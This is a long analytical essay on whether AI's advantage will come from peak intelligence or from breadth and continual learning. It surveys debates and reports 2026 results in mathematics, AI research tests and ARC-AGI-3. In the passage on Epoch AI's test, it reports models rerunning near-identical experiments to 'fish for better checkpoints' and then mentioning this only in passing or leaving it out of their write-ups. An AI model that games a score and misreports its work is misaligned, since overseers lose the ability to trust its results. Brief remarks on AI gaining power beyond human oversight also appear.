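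A reader of the post objected that communication is itself part of intelligence, since it takes place in the brain. Attempts to teach apes language support this objection. Some apes have learned a few hundred signs or symbols but have shown little that resembles human grammar. People can therefore probably learn language because of an improvement in the brain, even if that improvement is narrower than general problem-solving ability.

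Another reader accepted the story about language but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that if passing on knowledge made people powerful, AI should gain even more from it, because developers can copy a trained AI and may one day learn to merge several. The reader also quoted a saying that people are only just clever enough to have taken over the world, because ancestors who were clever enough would have done it earlier. But people probably had the necessary ability for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so a lack of ability can't be the only reason for the delay.

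The post's author agreed that AI would end up with most of the power on Earth if nobody restrained it. The dispute was over whether the source of its advantage would matter. If the advantage came from numbers and speed, people could restrict the chips AI ran on or stop the copies from communicating. The other reader replied that a group of AIs collectively far smarter than people would be about as hard to oversee as a single brilliant one. This reply suggests that AI would be powerful on either account of human history, but it doesn't show that better minds would be decisive, because copying and sharing would give human-level AI an advantage too.

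In a third exchange, a reader described the rectified linear unit, a simple mathematical function that became standard in neural networks. A paper in Nature described one of its advantages in 2000, but AI researchers largely ignored it for about a decade. The reader thought that an AI able to consider the whole literature could find many such neglected ideas. The author answered that this shows only that people reason imperfectly. Any mind with limited computing power has to skim most of what it reads, so a very advanced AI would also miss things that look obvious afterwards. That is true, but an AI could still miss far fewer of them than people do.

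### Pope and Kulveit on the human leap

Yudkowsky and Soares also use human evolution to predict how suddenly AI might improve. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's abilities begin to carry over to many new fields at once. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that humans made such a leap for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

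An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Its descendants inherit its genes and have to learn almost everything again. Human culture allowed part of each generation's learning to survive. Pope gives a rough calculation of how much this mattered, assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

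Evolution makes about one update in the same period, when some members of the generation leave more offspring than others. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what people learned, that would be about 126,000 updates per generation. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The exact ratio means little, because the calculation treats every update as equally valuable and he chose the one ten-thousandth as a cautious guess. But it shows how a small improvement in transmission could have enormously accelerated progress without a large change in the brain.

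Pope sees no comparable reserve of wasted learning in AI. Developers put most of their effort into training one large model, and don't start billions of small ones only to delete them. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but he notes that each also uses far more computation than the last. If training runs grow fivefold a year, all the earlier years' runs add up to only a quarter of the newest one:

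1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

Saving everything from those runs would therefore help much less than culture helped people. Pope concludes that forecasters should not use human evolution as evidence about AI at all. He compares those who do to engineers who worry that their cars will explode because another company's cars did, even though that company used landmines as hubcaps.

His argument is weaker for what models learn in use. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, open a new conversation and find that the model had retained none of it. Similarly, an animal's learning is lost when it dies if it couldn't teach its young. But developers don't use anything like a billion times more computing to run models than to train them, so even if models kept everything they learned in use, they should gain much less than humans did from culture.

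Kulveit's main objection is to the history. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* sums it up as a warning that researchers don't agree on which human innovation was the important one. Animals could already pass on some of what they had learned. Many young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10% of neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Kulveit finds it suspicious that so much machinery for imitation had evolved while an enormous advantage remained unused.

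He suggests instead that the turning point came when culture began to evolve in its own right, with ideas competing and combining across many brains. He imagines a magic spell that improves an animal's chances of reproducing by 50% but works only if the animal repeats 128 bits exactly. A species could have more than enough ability to pass on the spell and still gain nothing until one animal happened to find it, when the species' fortunes would change abruptly. If human culture began in a similar way, AI might also stumble on something that suddenly improves it.

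Pope's defenders can reply that none of the animal channels carries general knowledge about the world. A young beaver can't learn from its parents' dam how to design a better one. Kulveit answers that symbolic language, which can carry such knowledge, is the kind of invention that might arrive suddenly. I think Kulveit is right that this history can't rule out a jump in AI, but it doesn't make one likely. Kulveit also shares Pope's doubts about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution.

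Pope accepts that AI could improve very quickly if it began doing AI research or collecting its own training data. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that both closely parallel human culture, in which people work out better ways to teach others and create lessons and books for them to learn from. The dispute is therefore partly about how close a parallel must be to count as the same mechanism.

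Byrnes thinks Pope has described only part of how knowledge grows. People generate and transmit ideas, but they also select the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians could spend a month in a locked building with only pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics than before. With no new data, they would have to rely on their sense of which ideas fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck felt slow and clumsy beside some colleagues, but he had so much discernment that he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of his subject.

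Good judgement matters in experimental science too. Byrnes argues that in every field some people make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they know which experiments to run and what the results mean. If so, an AI with better judgement than any scientist could learn more from existing data. Some of this judgement comes from training and experience, though, rather than raw intelligence.

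The argument over human evolution may also matter less than its participants suppose, because culture could have been essential to people's rise and still be much less important to AI's. In a discussion of a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, one commenter observed that AI doesn't have to develop the way humans did. People depend on culture partly because they die, lose mental flexibility with age and can't enlarge their brains. An AI might keep learning for centuries and do within one mind what takes people a whole civilisation. It would still need to learn from others at first, since human knowledge is the best available starting point.

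### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that asking how intelligent AI will become is the wrong approach, because intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and nobody can measure it on a single scale. They prefer to ask about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have bodies and brains much like those of their distant ancestors but are far more powerful, because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. On this view, AI is one more tool that will make people more powerful, provided that they keep control of it.

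The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that a concept can be vague in close cases and still be useful in extreme ones. It borrows an example from a humorous 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which used similar reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a person. It is unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. If only tree shrews had existed so far, any forecast would need to account for the arrival of someone more intelligent.

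This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions but a weaker one to the point about power, since a brilliant person without allies or equipment may achieve very little. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons, because he could not have built one himself. The Manhattan Project eventually employed about 130,000 people. But they could not have built a bomb as soon as they did without physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, and another 130,000 construction workers would not have replaced those physicists. Intelligence and institutions each made the other more valuable, so crediting only one of them with the bomb is misleading.

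Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would help much with some important tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections depend partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would make errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the best possible accuracy.

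The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting ability has a limit but sees no reason why it should be at the human level. People didn't evolve to make the most accurate possible forecasts, and as populations have grown, past champions have repeatedly been surpassed. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political forecasts systematically, and he later identified "superforecasters" who did better than the previous best. By about 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus was combining many people's predictions into forecasts that beat most individuals'.

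This history also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Some of the progress came from finding better individual forecasters, but much of it came from teams, statistics and software, the kinds of improvement they emphasise. The history shows that forecasts can improve, but not how much a more intelligent forecaster would add.

In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could steer people towards particular answers in an online quiz better than paid human persuaders could. The AI was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz-takers money. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively, because the human persuaders were not trained professionals and losing a small quiz bonus is very different from giving up one's savings.

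In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both camps agree that the world would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. They use the term for AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build such a system on its own. They regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so the AI would have to learn from feedback in the real world, which takes time. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will reach this level much sooner, with progress speeding up dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research. The threshold both camps use is well above a typical person's ability, but it doesn't require a mind better than any human's.

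## The case that breadth and learning matter more than peak problem-solving

The ability to learn and adapt is part of the "strong AGI" that both of those camps have in mind. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks it is the main thing AI still lacks. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he writes that people are useful because they build up context, work out why something failed and pick up small improvements as they practise, and "not mainly" because of their raw intelligence.

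Patel had spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays with him. He rated them five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model passage by passage, its first suggestions were bad and he rewrote them. After about four paragraphs, it had seen enough of his style to make good suggestions. It lost all of this when the session ended, whereas his human editors had kept getting better.

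Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a line of beginners who get one attempt each. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next one, who has also never played. Patel doubts that any set of notes would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. He predicted that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

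Patel's second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembled one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that a person can do the job without anyone building a training programme for each small task, even though other laboratories prepare their slides differently and the biologist's other tasks change from day to day.

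Most of this evidence comes from one small business. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suspects that Patel's work is harder to automate than most office work because it is more personal. He quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought models were failing at three-hour programming tasks mostly because they got confused or worked badly on their own, and only sometimes because they couldn't learn on the job.

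Patel also says that top AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to their employers, while the least able people add almost nothing to knowledge work. Many ordinary engineers have as many years of practice, so experience alone can't explain the difference. The best researchers may learn more from the same experience, which would mean that ability still matters a great deal.

### Breadth, sample efficiency and continual learning

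Patel's argument combines breadth with sample efficiency, which is how much an AI learns from each example, and continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after training has finished. An AI can have any of these three abilities without the others.

Language models have breadth without continual learning, because developers train them on text about nearly everything and then stop. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes two systems that learn but lack breadth. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, but it can't do much else. A feature of the code editor Cursor keeps learning from over 400 million requests a day, but it only predicts a programmer's next edit, and it uses far more examples than any person would need.

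Continual learning is difficult because a neural network's knowledge is spread across its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Adjusting the weights to store something new tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly. Because of catastrophic forgetting, developers freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so a chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading saved notes.

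The three abilities are connected at work. One job produces little data, so a model that learns from it has to be sample-efficient. If every workplace is different, a model can't acquire all the breadth it needs in advance. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares current models to an employee who is always in the first hour of a new job.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed give a more general reason in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world. They have a commercial interest in the idea because they founded a company to build such agents.

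### How much less data people need

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million

Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is about 50,000 times the child's total, and 200 trillion is about a million times. There is a similar gap in driving, which a teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice.

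One objection is that evolution had already trained the child's brain. Patel replies that the human genome holds only a few gigabytes, far too little to store the contents of a large model. Evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning. Children also take in far more through their senses than through words, but people born blind or deaf miss much of this and are just as intelligent.

Perhaps models would need less data if they were larger, since the brain has more connections than any of them. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a language model's error from N, its number of weights, and D, the number of tokens in its training data:

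error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. Its data term could then be 1.82 times as large without increasing the total error, so it would need less data by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

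Patel rounds this to ten. Size alone therefore can't close a gap of 50,000 or more for models that follow this law, but a different learning method might follow a different law.

The comparison may still be somewhat unfair. A reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* pointed out in a comment that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model's first stage of training uses text that people wrote. The reader nonetheless believes the brain is much more sample-efficient.

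Models need much more data than people do to learn a skill, but this is often acceptable because a developer can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. It would never be worth training a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one. Poor sample efficiency matters most when data are scarce and nobody can repeat the experience. For example, a thousand copies of a model can practise fixing the same software, but they can't each run the same election campaign to find out which decision won it.

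### What bottleneck tasks do to the total

A model that is brilliant at most of a job may still leave slow work for people. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much this matters. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour project 100 times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain. The whole project then takes 10.9 hours, which is 9.2 times faster. Those 10 hours are bottleneck tasks, necessary work that AI has not sped up and that limits the overall gain.

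| Share of work sped up | Gain if that work is 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |

When the AI does 90% of the work, making it ten times faster again barely helps. Extending it to 99% of the work raises the overall speedup from 9.2 times to 50 times. Even extending it to 91% raises the speedup to 10.1 times, which is more than it would reach by doing the original 90% instantly.

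In Amdahl's formula, automating the last few tasks in a job matters far more than automating the first few. But as *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains, researchers usually count the share of a job's tasks that AI can do and assume that the effect on the job is proportional to it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reports a similar effect in practice in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Models can write far more code than a person, he says, but they don't make him or his colleagues 100 times more productive, because the models' judgement is weaker in places and they can't check their own work well enough.

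The formula supports Patel if people still do the remaining tasks because they know the workplace. But some tasks remain because they are intellectually hard, and a more intelligent model could take those over. The formula therefore favours whichever of breadth, learning or raw intelligence makes the last tasks possible to automate.

It also assumes that the list of tasks stays fixed, that every task is necessary, and that fast work can't replace slow work. None of these has to hold in a real organisation. Suppose a software team spends eight of the remaining ten hours debating which design to build, and could instead have AI build and test several. If that adds 80 hours' worth of work, which AI does 100 times faster, the project takes 0.9 + 0.8 + 2 = 3.7 hours and the gain rises to 27-fold. Changes can also reduce the gain. If the team keeps its debates and people need five extra hours to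 check the AI's work, the gain falls to 6.3-fold.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can automate several consecutive steps as one chain. Suppose AI can do steps one, two, four and five of a process, but a person does step three and so has to take over the work, understand it and hand it back. Once AI can do step three tolerably well, the firm might automate it even if a person would do it better, because that removes both handovers. A small improvement in one weak area can therefore produce a large gain.

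Jobs also gain new tasks. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns against treating a job as a fixed list of tasks to cross off as they are automated, because the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear. This makes p very hard to estimate. *AI’s most important number has never been measured* finds that published estimates of how much knowledge work has to stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now. None of them measures the minimum human time the work requires.

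Over longer periods, the share of work that machines do may matter more than a single speed-up suggests. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that, within a given task, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Moving a task to machines therefore brings continuing gains as the machines improve. At three points a year, their productivity relative to labour's would nearly double in 23 years.

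### Is learning part of intelligence?

Greenblatt objects to Patel's contrast between learning and raw intelligence because people usually count learning quickly as a sign of intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly told Patel that adapting to a new task and learning on the fly sounded like the same thing. Patel himself later called sample efficiency "one definition of intelligence" on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

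The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Learning a new task from two or three examples is close to what people mean by raw intelligence. Continual learning is different because it also requires remembering what one has learned. Someone with severe amnesia might solve a difficult puzzle but have to work it out again the next day. Breadth is different too, since a narrow program can be very good at learning within its field.

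Greenblatt suggests it is more useful to distinguish intelligence that shows within minutes, as on an IQ test, from intelligence that shows over months of feedback. People who have more of one tend to have more of the other, so an employer can learn something from a test about how well a person will do over months. AI models are relatively worse at the slower kind, so a high score on a hard exam is weaker evidence that a model will make a good employee than it would be for a person.

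### Notes, long contexts and retraining

An AI might not need to learn as people do if developers can give it the same information in another way. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls Patel's difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Few people have given a model all the documents and messages relevant to their job. Everything Lambert had published in his newsletter would come to about 500,000 tokens, by a model's estimate, and fit into the context window (the text a model can use at one time) of several existing models.

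Mowshowitz suggests giving the model a collection of Patel's past edits at the start of each session, since a few paragraphs were enough to improve its suggestions. Patel had also complained that a coding agent undid an improvement after shortening its record of their work. Mowshowitz would write the reason for the improvement into the code, as programmers do for one another. He also doubts the saxophone story, because a user, unlike a music teacher, can send in the same "student" in the same state as often as needed, with much longer notes and with tools.

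This seems right for preferences that someone can write down. A sponsor's message on the page for Patel's September 2026 round table describes an AI agent that uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits and clips for his team. An advertisement is weak evidence that the agent does this well, but choosing clips was one of the jobs he had complained about the year before.

Replacing a whole career's learning would be much harder. A reader who had worked on the problem for almost three years replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that an AI's working life could be one very long session. The reader saw three obstacles: a software engineer's career might fill a context a million times longer than existing ones, each new token takes more computation to produce as the context grows, and models gain a lot from the first few examples in their context but little from later ones. The reader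 thought better designs could eventually overcome all three.

On his podcast, Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. It needs about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so a million tokens take up about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Its weights, by contrast, store less than a tenth of a bit for each token of training data. He thinks this compression helps a learner to generalise. People who get better at a job mostly keep a few insights and habits and forget the exact details of each day.

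Developers can combine the two methods by retraining a model on what it learned in a session. In on-policy self-distillation, the model with a long session in its context acts as a teacher. The original model attempts the same kind of task without that context, and training pushes its prediction of each token towards the teacher's. It can then keep some of what it learned in the session without memorising the transcript, and nobody has to define a correct answer in advance. However, the method can only pass on what the model learned during the session.

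Forecasters have differed widely on when AI will learn on the job as well as people do. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds for 2032, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds for the end of 2028. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Nobody had yet demonstrated such a system.

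### Could a narrow AI researcher supply the breadth?

Kokotajlo's date was earlier because he expected AI to speed up AI research first, and that faster research would then solve continual learning. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible" and compared it to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. His reason was that millions of automated researchers would have to discover how to learn from experience while lacking learning abilities that children have.

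The joke is weaker than it sounds, because people can build machines with abilities they lack themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that a trained network and a learning algorithm generalise very differently. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games when trained on each. An AI that excelled only at AI research might therefore discover an algorithm that learns from little data, and other copies of the AI could use it to learn accountancy or biology.

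Patel has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. AI had recently solved famous problems in mathematics, and he thinks AI research suits the same strengths even better, because a developer can test whether a new training method works without a theory of why it works.

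*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) argues that today's models still lack breadth, since GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". The author now expects progress in narrow areas to remove that weakness. Researchers could measure the general ability to learn directly, for example by timing how long a model takes to master a video game it has never seen.

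Automated researchers would also have trouble learning. Current models learned about the transformer, the design most of them use, from millions of explanations and programs written by people. If automated researchers invented something equally important, no such material would exist. Forethought calls the work of creating it a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress but not stop it. Full-scale training runs are also expensive, so a researcher who needs thousands of them to learn which ideas work is at a disadvantage.

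In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the route will work soon. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering that large experiments require, but thinks this will make research easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics and still worse than people at most office jobs for several years, as *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes.

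### One model that learns every job

Continual learning would allow the merging that Patel imagined for automated firms, in which a central model in effect learns every job at once. In June 2025 Patel wrote that such a model might "functionally become a superintelligence" quite quickly, even without better algorithms.

In December, Patel added that the gains would probably shrink as more copies did the same job. A thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably learn little that the others hadn't. He also expected continual learning to arrive in imperfect versions that rival companies would quickly copy, so no single company would get far ahead.

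Merging may not work so neatly. Second Thoughts points out that learning accountancy and learning therapy could change a model's weights in incompatible ways. A model working as an accountant would also have learned clients' secrets, which the central model should not absorb.

Greenblatt adds that learning from few examples might take a lot of computation. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime and expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. If AI could learn as well as the best people from the same amount of data and computation, it would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He concludes that AI will either remain less sample-efficient than people or need more computation for each example.

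If pooling did work, the model might only match a typical new employee on its first day in any one job, while knowing far more than any employee about the other jobs. It would not necessarily be a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' standard, since a large group of experts might still outperform it. But it would be human-level only in that each copy learned about as well as a person, and it might soon surpass the human level in any particular job.

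## What the AI systems of 2026 show about peak ability and breadth

No developer has yet built a model that learns every job. But the models of 2026 match or beat the best people at some tasks and do worse than an ordinary employee at others, and this unevenness lets us test many of the arguments so far.

### Two results in mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The problem dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one straight line, which would make the primes about as regular as they could be. For example, about 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard formula for estimating this number is off by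 at most about 1.1 million.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Such a proof could still go wrong if the code proved a slightly different statement or the checking program had a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis already in Lean's shared library and found them identical. They also ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, and certified the result within a day. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports his own checks, which also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines.

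Alpöge chose to try adapting a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 on a simpler, related problem. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. But it is hard to find anything in the whole numbers that corresponds to being zero ten times over.

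Alpöge had seen two ideas, one of them new, work together in a small test case, and he found the setting where they might solve the full problem. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain can stand in for one repeated zero. For a sum over the first X whole numbers, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum over a million numbers would use a thousand lifts. Much of the remaining work was in an area Alpöge did not know well, and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof before he had fully mastered it.

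In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a smaller new result. It is unclear how much of the later success came from Alpöge's guidance and how much from three more months of work on the models.

Another result from the same autumn needed no such guidance. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. A method that took 2^(n/1,000) steps would be consistent with the hypothesis, but one that took 2^√n steps would refute it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.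 An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", and Anthropic's researchers then helped improve the presentation. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result.

The Claude model produced 14 million tokens in finding the algorithm. By Epoch AI's estimate that a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, that is 58 days of thought:

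14,000,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 58

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of the public model Claude Fable 5.2 as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the same amount of text would cost $560. The internal model may cost more, and the total may leave out failed attempts. Still, this looks like the work of one very good mind over three months rather than a result of sheer numbers. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, so fewer of them had probably tried to refute it.

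These results surprised people who follow the field. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, and superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of them by the end of the year.

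Williams also describes a rival 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. He had shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If it is correct, one person also solved the problem, and Alpöge's proof is weaker evidence that AI can do mathematics that no human can.

### How much of this is knowledge?

Both results drew on an unusual range of mathematics. Alpöge was astonished by how much of number theory his proof needed. The 3-SAT paper has 92 references, which include papers on logic problems and several on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few specialists in such problems would have thought to use.

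Mathematicians collectively knew nearly all of this already, but no single person did. The results therefore give some support to Henrich and Muthukrishna, who see invention mainly as the recombination of existing ideas. The results also suggest that it matters a great deal whether the ideas are in one mind or scattered among thousands, since a large, well-connected profession had the same literature for decades and did not find the 3-SAT algorithm.

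Mathematics also suits current AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for correct reasoning millions of times during training. Williams says the ability needed for the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and models might keep struggling to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

### Research that is harder to check

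The results of AI research are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than the success of a wedding. A developer can measure whether a new training method works, but each measurement takes time and money, and the result may be due to chance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips. Each model had to invent a method for improving a partly trained language model, and the new method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The technique came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

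On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it also slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared the two after equal training time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

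Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human technique. Fable 5.1 also tried, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So these models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

This was a very demanding comparison because most research projects fail, and Epoch AI measured the models against one that had succeeded. A typical human researcher given the same 3,000 hours might also have achieved nothing. The test shows that the models fell well short of successful researchers, but not that they were worse than average ones, and it covers only one problem.

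In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave well-resourced AI agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, warns that agents have mostly shown progress on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Open-ended research also requires noticing that an approach has failed and starting again.

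People who have spent months on a question are good at finding faults in someone else's answer, though they may also favour their own approach. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In November, the testing organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities AI needs for this kind of research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

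### Memory and reasoning on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. About 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to skill at puzzles, provided the human baseline.

The first ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

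In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and lost the private reasoning behind them. The other set-up preserved its reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the older parts when the record grew too long. The model and the games were the same. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
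|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the games had been too hard for Astra's reasoning, preserving its earlier thoughts could not have helped this much. With those thoughts available, it hardly mattered how much the model reasoned before each action. Without them, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score, probably because the model used the extra effort to work out things it had already worked out before. (The score with no reasoning at all is oddly high. One possible explanation is that the model then had to put all its thinking into its notes, which it could keep.)

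OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Enabling the settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it produced to a sixth. In the standard set-up, Sol was like a chess player who forgets the plan after every move and has only the list of moves and a few brief notes to go on.

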